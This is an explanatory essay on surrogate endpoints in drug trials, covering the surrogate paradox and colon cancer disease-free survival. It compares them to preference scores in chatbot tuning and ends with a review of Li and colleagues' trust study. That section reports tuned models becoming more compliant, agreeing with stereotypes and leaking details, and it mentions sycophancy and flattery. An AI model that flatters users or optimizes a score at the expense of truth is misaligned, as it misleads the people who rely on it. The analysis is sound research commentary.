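In other cases the surrogate does lie on a causal path to the disease, but there are several such paths and the treatment affects only that one. A drug that only lowers LDL, for example, doesn't affect high blood pressure, smoking or diabetes, which also lead to heart disease. Its benefit is real but may be smaller than a doctor would hope from looking at all of a patient's risk factors together.

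A treatment can also have effects that the surrogate doesn't capture, as torcetrapib did when it raised aldosterone. This is the most dangerous of the patterns Fleming and DeMets describe. If the surrogate isn't on the disease's causal path, the treatment is useless, and if the treatment leaves another causal path untouched, it helps less than expected, but neither problem would have caused deaths in ILLUMINATE.

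### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the surrogate paradox its formal definition in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*. They wrote it in terms of average causal effects (ACE), meaning the average change that would follow if someone actually intervened. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the outcome, and with higher values better for both S and T, the paradox is

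ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → T) > 0, but ACE(Z → T) < 0

In the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate on average, improving the surrogate would improve the outcome on average, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. This definition is stricter than the usual description, which requires only a correlation between surrogate and outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) stresses that knowing the surrogate has a beneficial causal effect isn't enough to exclude the paradox.

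In *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) traced the looser version to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns these sources into questions that researchers can ask before trusting a surrogate. Answering them takes judgment as well as data.

The treatment may have **an opposing direct effect**, harming patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the drug did in the invented heartbeat trial. Similarly, preference tuning could make a chatbot's answers clearer, which users like, but also make it more likely to repeat private information, which the score doesn't measure.

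**Confounding.** Something else may improve both the surrogate and the outcome, like the background advantage in the extreme case that Xu and colleagues constructed. Looking within a single treatment group doesn't remove the problem. Similarly, a chatbot's answers to easy questions may be both true and well written. Raters can then seem to reward truth when they are rewarding the writing, and tuning on their ratings improves only the writing.

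**Different individuals.** The treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom it doesn't matter, and worsen it in people for whom it does. Take 1,000 invented patients who all start with a reading of 50 on some blood test and a 15% risk of death:

| Patients | Drug's effect on the reading | Effect of one extra point on risk | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | +10 points | none | 0 |
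| 200 | −5 points | −1 percentage point | +10 |

The drug raises the average reading by 7 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5). Each extra point lowers the average risk of death by 0.2 percentage points, because it helps only a fifth of the patients. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted fall in risk of 1.4 percentage points, or 14 fewer deaths. But the drug causes 10 more deaths, all among the 200 patients whose readings it lowered, even though it has no side effects and a higher reading protects people on average. Similarly, tuning could raise a chatbot's score a lot on requests for poems, where truth hardly matters, and lower it slightly on medical questions, where a higher score would have meant a truer answer.

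Averages can also hide harm to a minority. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes how a treatment can harm some people through effects that bypass the surrogate, even when it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody.

A surrogate can lead to poor choices even when it moves in the same direction as the outcome for every patient. Xu and colleagues give an example in which everyone benefits from a treatment, but the surrogate improves most in those who benefit least. Suppose the treatment adds 5 points to the surrogate and 1 to the outcome in half the patients, and 3 points to both in the rest. A doctor with enough medicine for only half of them would follow the surrogate and treat the first group, improving their outcome by 1 point, while choosing patients at random would give an average improvement of 2 points.

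Researchers can rule out the paradox if they can establish three things, which *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

- Within each treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values have better outcomes.
- Whatever cutoff one picks for the surrogate, at least as many treated patients as untreated patients exceed it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated ones do at least as well.

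The last requirement is a relaxed form of Prentice's fourth condition, since a researcher who only wants to avoid approving a harmful drug can let the treated patients do better. Checking it still takes outcome data, but checking the requirement about cutoffs does not. The cutoff check would have revealed the problem with the drug in the table, because all the untreated patients had readings above 47 but only 80% of the treated ones did. The average reading alone would not have shown this.

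### Principal stratification

Patients with the same surrogate value may have reached it for different reasons, which weakens comparisons between them. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, therefore proposed grouping patients by the two surrogate values each would have, with and without the treatment. Being assigned to treatment doesn't change either value, so comparing treated and untreated patients within such a group shows a causal effect.

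In the invented heartbeat trial, 20% of patients had suppressed beats without the drug and 80% with it. If the drug never undoes suppression, then 20% would have suppressed beats either way, 60% only with the drug, and 20% in neither case. A good surrogate has to meet what Frangakis and Rubin called causal necessity. *Informed decision‐making* explains that this means the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it affects. Here, the drug should make no difference to deaths among patients whose beats it doesn't change.

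It is hard to tell who these patients are. Of every 100 people on the drug, 80 have suppressed beats, but 20 of those 80 would have had suppressed beats anyway, and no measurement identifies them. Of every 100 people on the placebo, 80 have unsuppressed beats, and 20 of those 80 would not have responded to the drug. Each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two surrogate values is always missing. Researchers can fill the gap only with assumptions, for example that the drug never undoes suppression.

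Margueritte and colleagues show that even with infinitely many randomized trials, we could not determine how a treatment's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on the outcome across individuals.

Preference tuning is easier to study in this respect. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but a developer can send the same prompt to a model before and after tuning and score both answers. The developer can then find the prompts whose scores stayed the same and check whether the answers became less truthful. If they did, the training changed truthfulness in a way the score doesn't capture. The comparison needs several answers per prompt, because a model's answers vary between attempts. It also works better with a reward model than with live users, who rarely have the same conversation twice.

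## Colon cancer, where a surrogate passed the test across trials

Many randomized trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery have measured both the surrogate and survival. Doctors lacked such a body of trials when they relied on extra heartbeats and HDL.

Surgeons can often remove a colon tumor completely, but in many patients the cancer comes back. Patients take adjuvant chemotherapy after the operation to try to kill any cancer cells left behind. The traditional final outcome in trials of this treatment is overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause, measured over five years of follow-up. The surrogate is disease-free survival (DFS), the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, measured over three years.

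### Relapse and survival in 18 trials

Daniel Sargent and colleagues in the ACCENT group, which pools data from colon cancer trials, published the main validation in 2005, using the records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials. Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) report in *Exploring and validating surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer* that every trial included fluorouracil, an old and widely used chemotherapy drug, and that half of the trials had a group that received no chemotherapy. Some trials tested several treatments, so there were 25 comparisons in all.

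About 80% of relapses happened within three years, and 91% of the patients who relapsed in that time died before five years. So DFS at three years largely predicted who would die within five years.

Across the 25 comparisons, a treatment's effect on three-year DFS also correlated with its effect on five-year survival, with a coefficient of 0.92. Significance tests on the two measures led to the same conclusion in 23 of the 25. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a death counts in both measures. The ACCENT group warned that a barely significant gain in DFS might not become a significant gain in survival.

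In May 2004, before the paper came out, the FDA's advisers voted unanimously for DFS as a primary endpoint in adjuvant colon cancer trials, according to The Pink Sheet's *Colon Cancer Adjuvant Therapies Should Show 3-Year Disease-Free Survival, Cmte. Says* (2004). Oxaliplatin became the first drug approved for adjuvant treatment of colon cancer based on DFS, although its trial had shown no survival benefit after a median follow-up of four years. The trial's final results supported the decision. André, Boni and colleagues later reported that, among its 2,246 patients, those who took oxaliplatin had better overall survival by six years.

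### How to test a surrogate across trials

The method comes mainly from Daniels and Hughes (1997) and from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000). It treats each trial as one data point and tests whether trials with larger treatment effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome in each trial. In cancer trials, these are usually hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means that at any given time, patients on the treatment die at 80% of the rate of patients in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers take the logarithm of the ratio, so that no difference becomes zero and a benefit becomes negative.

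Both numbers come from a limited number of patients, so both contain error:

estimated effect = true effect + sampling error

Ignoring sampling error can make a good surrogate look poor. Suppose sampling error makes up a fifth of the variation in each set of estimates, and the errors are independent. A true R² of 0.90 would then appear as 0.90 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. But the same patients supply both estimates, so the errors are correlated. If the treatment group happens to contain healthier people, the drug will look better than it is on both relapse and survival, which raises the apparent correlation. Researchers therefore use individual patient records to estimate the size of the errors and how strongly they are correlated, and then correct for both.

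The last step is to fit a straight line through the corrected effects:

true effect on outcome = intercept + slope × true effect on surrogate + remainder

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that this line explains. An R² of 1 means the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means the line doesn't help predict it.

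When Burzykowski and colleagues applied this to the ACCENT data, they got the line

log HR for death at five years = 0.03 + 0.90 × log HR for relapse or death at three years

where HR is the hazard ratio. If a new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.75 for DFS, its logarithm is −0.288, so the line predicts 0.03 − 0.259 = −0.229. That is a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death. The benefit shrinks a little between relapse and survival, though the slope's standard error of 0.20 means that it may not shrink at all. The correlation was 0.92, as in the original analysis, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.85.

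### Strong in patients, weak across trials

A surrogate can predict which patients do well and still fail this test. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery and have no cancer left in the tissue when surgeons operate, which doctors call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse, death and similar events (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level R² was 0.03, so how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed those events.

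Four invented drugs show how this can happen. In each trial, 20% of the control patients have a complete response. Those patients have a 10% risk of death, and the rest have a 30% risk. Each drug increases the number of complete responses and also raises or lowers every patient's risk in some other way. All figures are in percentage points.

| Drug | Rise in complete responses | Change in deaths through response | Change in deaths by other routes | Total change in deaths |
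|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| B | +20 | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| C | +30 | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| D | +40 | −8 | +3 | −5 |

In every group of every trial, patients with a complete response have a risk of death 20 percentage points lower than the other patients. But the best-fitting straight line through the four trials is flat, so the R² is zero. Drug C produces three times as many extra responses as drug A but prevents fewer deaths.

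Buyse and colleagues add a cause separate from side effects and differences in patients' health. Doctors see the surrogate and act on it. If a tumor has not responded completely, they may use stronger drugs after surgery. When those drugs work, patients who started on the weaker treatment catch up, and the difference in survival disappears. This can hide the relationship between response and survival across trials even if a complete response prolongs life.

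Schultzberg, who applies the same method to AI releases, proved that a surrogate can meet Prentice's conditions within every trial but have no predictive value across trials, and that a surrogate can predict perfectly across trials despite failing the conditions in every one.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor can't tell from an R² of 0.85 how large an effect on DFS is needed to predict a benefit on the outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure of this. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts such a benefit at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%.

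To find the threshold, researchers draw limits on both sides of the fitted line, wide enough to contain the true survival effect of a new trial 95% of the time. When the effect on DFS is weak, zero lies between the limits, so the treatment may have no effect on survival. As the effect on DFS gets stronger, the limits move down with the line. The threshold is the weakest effect on DFS at which even the less favorable limit shows a survival benefit.

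Burzykowski and colleagues put the surrogate threshold effect for three-year disease-free survival at a hazard ratio of 0.81, or −0.21 on the log scale. Their other figures roughly reproduce this. At that value, the regression line predicts a log hazard ratio for overall survival of 0.03 + 0.90 × (−0.21) = −0.16. The prediction variance is about 0.008, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.008, or about 0.18. The less favorable limit is −0.16 + 0.18 = 0.02, which is zero apart from rounding.

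So a drug has to cut the rate of relapse or death by at least 19% for us to be confident that it prolongs life. A drug that cuts it by 10% probably prolongs life, but might shorten it. The 19% threshold is for a trial big enough to measure the effect on DFS without error, so a real trial needs to show a larger cut.

The threshold also shows what researchers lose by looking earlier:

| When DFS is compared | Correlation with effect on five-year survival | Threshold (hazard ratio) | Cut in relapse or death needed |
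|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 3 years | 0.92 | 0.81 | 19% |

The correlation at one year looks respectable, but few cancer drugs reduce relapses by 39%, so DFS at one year would rarely settle anything.

Burzykowski and colleagues then tested the line on three Japanese trials that had not been used to fit it. The trials included 5,233 patients with colon or rectal cancer and gave eight comparisons. The observed effect on survival fell within the predicted limits in all eight, and the prediction had the right direction in six. Falling within the limits was fairly easy because they were wide. In one rectal cancer comparison, the predicted hazard ratio for death was 0.76, with limits from about 0.52 to 1.10, and the observed ratio was 0.88. None of the eight predictions was precise enough to establish a benefit. However, they were about as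 precise as a direct estimate from five years of deaths, and they were available two years sooner.

### New drugs and longer lives after relapse

The ACCENT group limited its conclusion to treatments based on fluorouracil. The fitted line relates those drugs' effects on relapse to their effects on survival, which include any harm the drugs did in other ways. A drug with a new mechanism may do a different amount of harm or good, which the old trials couldn't show. A surrogate's intervention class is the set of treatments for which researchers have validated it, and a prediction for a drug outside the class requires assuming that the drug behaves like those inside it. The Japanese trials were a weak test of this assumption because they used oral drugs from the same chemical family as fluorouracil.

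The relationship can also change while the drugs stay the same, because it depends on what happens to patients after the surrogate is measured. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Buyse and colleagues report that its trial-level R² was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when doctors had only fluorouracil-based drugs to offer once the cancer grew. A later analysis of 22 trials, with almost ten times as many patients, found an R² of 0.46. By then more treatments were available to patients after their cancer grew, which probably obscured the effect of their first treatment.

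Something similar could have happened to DFS in colon cancer. *Survival following recurrence in stage II and III colon cancer* found that patients in the ACCENT data lived for a median of 13.3 months after relapse, and that those who had joined trials more recently lived longer. If people live long enough after a relapse, many of those who relapse within three years will still be alive at five. *Association between disease free survival and overall survival when survival is prolonged* simulated this by doubling the time from relapse to death. The R² fell to 0.51 for five-year survival but was 0.67 at six years and 0.70 at seven, so longer follow-up restored part of the relationship.

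Disease-free survival performed better as a surrogate in real trials than in the simulation. Yin, Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival in stage III*, analyzed nine trials from 1998 to 2009, with 18,396 patients. The R² for five-year survival was 0.82 or 0.92, depending on the statistical model, and it rose with longer follow-up. The three trials that tested biologics, a newer type of drug, gave consistent results, though three trials are limited evidence on their own.

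All of those patients had stage III cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes. According to Saad and Buyse (2020), in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, the evidence is weaker for stage II cancer, which has not spread to the lymph nodes, and nobody seems to have formally validated a surrogate for rectal cancer.

Immunotherapy raises the question of whether DFS still predicts overall survival when a drug works by a different mechanism. ReachMD's *Atezolizumab Plus FOLFOX Improves DFS in Stage III dMMR Colon Cancer* (2026) describes a trial of atezolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumors, in patients whose tumors can't repair certain errors in their DNA. Adding it to chemotherapy improved three-year DFS but also caused more severe side effects, and overall survival was only a secondary endpoint. Preventing relapse in these patients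 very likely prolongs some lives, but we can't estimate by how much from the line fitted to fluorouracil trials.

For a preference score, a new training method is the nearest equivalent of a new mechanism. If gains in the score had predicted gains in truthfulness across 20 rounds of DPO, that would be only weak evidence that they would do so in a first round of PPO with a different reward model.

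### How many surrogates pass

Few surrogates have evidence as good as this. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), published in JAMA, looked for meta-analyses of trials on 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. It found none for 22 of them. Research on the other 15 covered 109 surrogate-outcome pairs, 59 of which had a published correlation or R². Only 10 of the 59 had any estimate that met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence, a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72. DFS in colon cancer would meet that standard. The lack of published meta-analyses doesn't show that the 22 surrogates are bad.

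*Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival. In colorectal cancer, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* examined 12 proposed surrogates and found consistently good evidence only for disease-free survival (DFS). DFS had a median R² of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumor shrinkage.

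Regulators also use weaker surrogates. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counted about 194 uses of surrogates to approve cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of these, the surrogate was new to that type of cancer, and its link to survival there was often weak or absent. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* cites a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, five had improved survival in randomized trials, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown. Some of the 18 may be better than this suggests, since patients often go on to other treatments that even out survival between the groups.

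### Accelerated approval

Under US law, a surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to do so can support accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. After accelerated approval, the company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. The agency granted 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, about three quarters of them for cancer, according to AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals*.

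The FDA lists the surrogates it accepts in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. DFS after colon cancer surgery can support accelerated or traditional approval for drugs with many different mechanisms, although the agency still decides case by case and considers the mechanism. Complete response in breast cancer can support only accelerated approval, which is still generous given its R² of 0.03. Buyse and colleagues call the FDA's position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable, because doctors need to know which patients should have more treatment.

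The best-known withdrawal involved bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumors. In 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. In the trial behind that decision, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy lengthened median progression-free survival by more than five months but did not significantly lengthen overall survival. Further trials found a smaller delay in progression and no significant gain in survival, and some patients had severe high blood pressure or bleeding. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011, almost four years after granting it. The agency's table still lists progression-free survival as an acceptable surrogate endpoint for breast cancer.

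The newest addition is for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors used to judge new myeloma drugs by the share of patients whose disease shrank. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of MRD and Complete Response* reports that this share is now often above 60% to 70% in patients who have relapsed and about 90% in new patients. That leaves little room to show that one drug is better than another. Minimal residual disease (MRD) is a more sensitive measure, based on tests for the few cancer cells remaining after treatment.

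In April 2024 the FDA's advisers unanimously found MRD acceptable for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, according to *FDA proposes new endpoints for multiple myeloma drug trials* (Becker's Hospital Review). The agency published its draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma*, in January 2026. Companies must still confirm the benefit afterward with progression-free or overall survival, according to *FAQ* (Feldman, 2026). By April, commenters were asking the agency to extend the draft to other blood cancers, according to *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (Craven, 2026). MRD would then be used beyond the disease for which the advisers had approved it, though the FDA already accepts it for one kind of leukemia.

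### When patients cannot wait

Waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. Among patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose tumors make too much of the protein HER2, it takes about 6 years for 20% to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die. Buyse and colleagues found a trial-level R² of 0.85 for DFS in this group after leaving out one outlying trial. If the FDA insisted on overall survival data, many women would relapse while an effective drug was still in testing.

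The same reasoning can justify a much weaker surrogate. Suppose that a new drug, if it works, would save 100 lives in the years that a survival trial takes, and that if it doesn't work, its side effects would cost 20. With p as the probability that it works, early approval saves lives on average when

100 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1 in 6. For a disease with no good treatment, a surrogate that makes success merely plausible may be enough. If the numbers are the other way round, with 20 lives to gain and 100 to lose, p must be above 5 in 6. Torcetrapib was closer to this second situation, because its patients already had statins and most of them would have lived through the trial on statins alone.

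This argument depends on someone finding out later whether the drug works. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could lose them an approval. It gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In 2016 the FDA approved it against the advice of its own scientific staff, because the drug slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The agency later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the Federation wrote its memo, nobody had completed a trial confirming that any of the four helped patients.

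Chatbot developers can rarely justify a surrogate by arguing that users can't wait for the real outcome to be measured. A developer can run TruthfulQA before releasing a model instead of inferring truthfulness from a preference score. A surrogate is easier to justify when the harm takes months of ordinary use to appear, for example if people gradually come to rely on a chatbot that flatters them.

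## An experiment that measured five trust dimensions before and after preference tuning

Li and colleagues ran five trust tests on four language models before and after preference tuning. They wanted to know whether training on ordinary human preferences, collected without bias or privacy in mind, also makes a model more trustworthy. On average, machine ethics improved, toxicity barely changed, and bias, truthfulness and privacy got worse. Li and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

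### Four models and two ways of tuning them

Three of the models came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and had 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fourth was Meta's Llama-7B, which Li and colleagues added to see whether the pattern held outside Pythia. They didn't go below 1.4 billion parameters because smaller models couldn't reliably answer in the format the tests required.

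The preferences came from Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset. Li and colleagues used about 100,000 examples, each with a conversation, one answer that a human rater chose and one they rejected. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The rater chose the answer in which the assistant claimed to know nothing about stealing, and rejected the one in which it recommended night because of the security cameras.

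Li and colleagues first used SFT to make each model imitate the chosen answers, then tuned one copy of the SFT model with PPO and another with DPO. PPO used the reward model with 69% accuracy, which other developers had built from the same examples. The penalty weights were 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, which correspond to an optimization pressure β of 20 and 10. Counting the original, this gave four versions of each model, or 16 in all, and they tested every version on all five dimensions.

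### What changed at each step

| Trust dimension | Measure | Overall change | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Wrongful acts the model missed | 56.8% before, 38.3% after PPO, 40.3% after DPO | Both steps |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations, from 0 to 1 | Negligible | Slightly up in SFT, down again in PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of stereotypes the model agreed with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Mostly SFT |
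| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down about 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Private details the model disclosed | Up about 12% | Mostly PPO and DPO |

The percentages usually quoted from this study are relative changes. The 31% improvement in machine ethics means that the share of missed acts fell by 17.5 percentage points, from 56.8% to 39.3%. The 150% increase in bias is also relative.

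Li and colleagues also repeated some tests using a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to tell the models to ignore human morals. The models did worse on bias and ethics with this prompt than without it, but tuning changed their scores in the same direction. Toxicity again changed very little.

### More answers of "yes"

The bias and ethics questions both end with "Between Yes and No, I choose". The bias questions ask whether the model agrees with a stereotype, so "yes" is the bad answer. The ethics questions ask whether an act, such as squinting at another student's exam, is morally wrong. Every act in the ethics test is wrong, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on that test.

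Before tuning, the models answered "yes" to fewer than 40% of the stereotypes and about 43% of the wrongful acts. After PPO, they answered "yes" to more than 80% of the stereotypes and about 62% of the acts. A greater tendency to answer "yes" could therefore explain both the study's best result and its worst.

A uniform shift toward "yes" can't be the whole explanation, because agreement rose by more than 40 points on stereotypes and by only about 18 on wrongful acts. But the ethics test can't show whether the models got any better at telling right from wrong, because it includes no harmless acts. A model that had learned something about morality would say "no" to those, while one that had only learned to say "yes" would condemn them too. Li and colleagues took the acts from a benchmark that also contains harmless ones, but left those out because they were most interested in whether models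 detect wrongdoing.

Machine ethics is the only clear improvement in the study. The test measured whether models label acts as wrong, not how they behave, and Li and colleagues point out that a model can give ethical-sounding answers without being able to detect immoral acts. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *AI Alignment*, a summary for business readers, nevertheless concludes from this improvement that current techniques are "particularly effective at instilling ethical behavior".

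### Truthfulness scores close to guessing

A model that guessed at random among TruthfulQA's four or five options would get 20% to 25%. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Li and colleagues gave the accuracy of each model:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

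The untuned models were only 12 to 18 points better than guessing. After SFT and PPO, the larger model did about as well as guessing, and the smaller one did much worse.

A model can score below chance on TruthfulQA because it has learned the misconceptions used as wrong options, or because it doesn't answer in the required form. Li and colleagues told the models to repeat the correct option and counted anything else as a failure to follow the format. With a chance rate of 22.5%, a model that picks an option at random 60% of the time and writes something else the rest of the time would score 0.60 × 22.5%, or 13.5%, almost exactly what Pythia-2.8B got after SFT.

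In the final paper, the untuned models followed the format between 91.8% of the time (the smallest Pythia model) and 100% (Llama-7B), but the paper gives no such figures for the tuned models. SFT on free-flowing conversations could easily make a model worse at repeating an option from a list. Even an answer in roughly the right form can be hard to mark. In the paper's example, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

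So some of the 25% fall may have occurred because the models got worse at taking multiple-choice tests. They may also have become less truthful, but the test can't distinguish between these two causes.

### Imitating good answers and optimizing a score

SFT caused most of the change in bias and truthfulness, but it does not optimize a preference score, since it uses neither the reward model nor the rejected answers. Most of the damage on these two dimensions therefore happened before preference optimization began. To measure the effect of optimizing the score, we have to compare each PPO or DPO model with the SFT model it started from. A comparison with the original model would also include the effects of SFT.

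SFT also uses preferences, since the model imitates answers that raters selected. But the raters only chose between two answers, both written by a language model, and imitating 100,000 chatbot answers probably changes a model a lot even if nobody selects the better ones. Li and colleagues could have checked this by training another copy on the rejected answers. If its bias had risen just as much, the raters' preferences would not have been the cause.

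The toxicity results suggest that imitating chosen answers can make a model more toxic even when raters tend to choose the less toxic answer. Li and colleagues ran the toxicity detector on the training data and found that 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the chosen answers also imitates the toxic ones among them, which may be why toxicity rose slightly in SFT. Toxicity then fell with PPO and DPO, which use the difference between chosen and rejected answers.

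In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested the two steps separately. They built the software that Li and colleagues later used for training, and tried it on Pythia models with the helpfulness part of the same dataset. They also applied PPO to some models without SFT. The table gives Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

| Training | TriviaQA accuracy |
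|---|---|
| None | 15.1% |
| SFT | 2.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 3.0% |
| PPO without SFT | 14.9% |

SFT removed most of the model's trivia accuracy, and PPO barely changed it. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the loss comes mainly from SFT. Yet people preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's at least 60% of the time at every model size. General knowledge isn't one of the five trust dimensions, but it is close enough to truthfulness to make SFT the likelier cause of any loss there too.

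Privacy is the main case where the harm came from PPO and DPO. But the user in this test asks for a detail they supplied a moment earlier, such as a phone number, so the model reveals no secret by repeating it. The test measures whether a model follows an earlier instruction or a later request that conflicts with it, and tuning made models somewhat more likely to follow the request. Doing so would be a serious fault in a customer-service chatbot that holds other people's data, but the test doesn't cover that situation.

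### The compliance explanation

Li and colleagues think that the models learned to comply. Much of the dataset rewards helpful answers, and a model trained on them may become more inclined to agree with what users claim and to do what they last asked. This would explain both the agreement with stereotypes and the privacy leaks. (Why raters reward agreement in the first place is a separate question, which the withdrawn GPT-4o update raises more directly.)

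Helpfulness ratings can reward compliance with harmful requests. Havrilla and colleagues, for example, told their raters to ignore the harm in such requests when judging which answer was more helpful. Li and colleagues' raters had different instructions, and the HH dataset also includes comparisons for harmlessness. A direct test would tune one copy of a model on the helpfulness examples and another on the harmlessness examples. Li and colleagues instead tried to trace the changes to individual training examples.

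They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test example would change if a given training example counted for slightly more. With L for the error (or "loss"), z for the training example and z′ for the test example, the formula is

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which shows how the error changes as each parameter changes. If training on z and training on z′ would move the parameters in the same direction, then training on z reduces the error on z′ and the influence is negative. H describes how the gradient changes, and the formula uses it to correct for some parameters having a much larger effect than others. For Pythia-6.9B, H would have 6.9 billion rows and as many columns, far too many to compute. Li and colleagues therefore compressed the changes that training had made to each model, then used an approximation called DataInf.

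Each test example paired the model's answer to a trust test before a training step with its answer after that step. A training example scored highly if it pushed the model from the old answer toward the new one. PPO doesn't train the language model directly on the recorded preference pairs, so for that step the researchers traced the influence through the reward model. They then scaled the scores to between −1 and 1, flipped the sign so that a positive score meant an example contributed to the change, and averaged over all the training examples.

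The averages partly match the test results. For Pythia-6.9B, the average contribution to the privacy change was 0.040 in SFT, 0.088 in PPO and 0.124 in DPO. For Llama-7B, the average for bias was 0.115 in SFT, 0.044 in PPO and 0.027 in DPO. In Pythia-2.8B, however, SFT caused most of the rise in bias, but its average contribution was slightly lower than PPO's (0.099 against 0.108).

Li and colleagues also picked out examples that looked harmful and checked their scores, which mostly matched expectations. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are dumb, and the chosen answer begins by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. The researchers picked this example by reading it, so its score doesn't show that the method could have found it among 100,000 others, though such an example plausibly makes a model more biased.

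In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, a separate group, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), tested that ability. They mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless training data, got the trained model to produce harmful answers, and used several methods to identify the training example that most influenced those answers. When half of the data was harmful, DataInf identified a harmful example 92.5% of the time on a Llama 2 model. When 8% was harmful, it did so 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. A simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the examples identified a harmful one 97.7% of the time.

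Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results with other approximations in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the examples that have a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, so that they knew where each model had learned it. The examples with high influence were relevant on average but often didn't have the property. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test question, which in the bias test could be an answer that begins with "yes".

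The method also has a theoretical problem. Li and colleagues justify it by noting that their loss functions are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The losses are convex in the scores or probabilities that go into them, but not in a neural network's parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Compliance remains a plausible explanation for the changes, but the attribution scores add little support for it.

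### No reward gains to compare with the outcomes

For a trial-level validation like the one in colon cancer, we would need both the change in the preference score and the change in the trust dimension from each training run. Li and colleagues report only the change in the trust dimension. They don't give the reward model's average score for any version of any model, or the KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model's 69% accuracy was the same in all four PPO runs, so it can't explain why the runs turned out differently. Without the changes in preference score, nobody can calculate a trial-level R² or a surrogate threshold effect.

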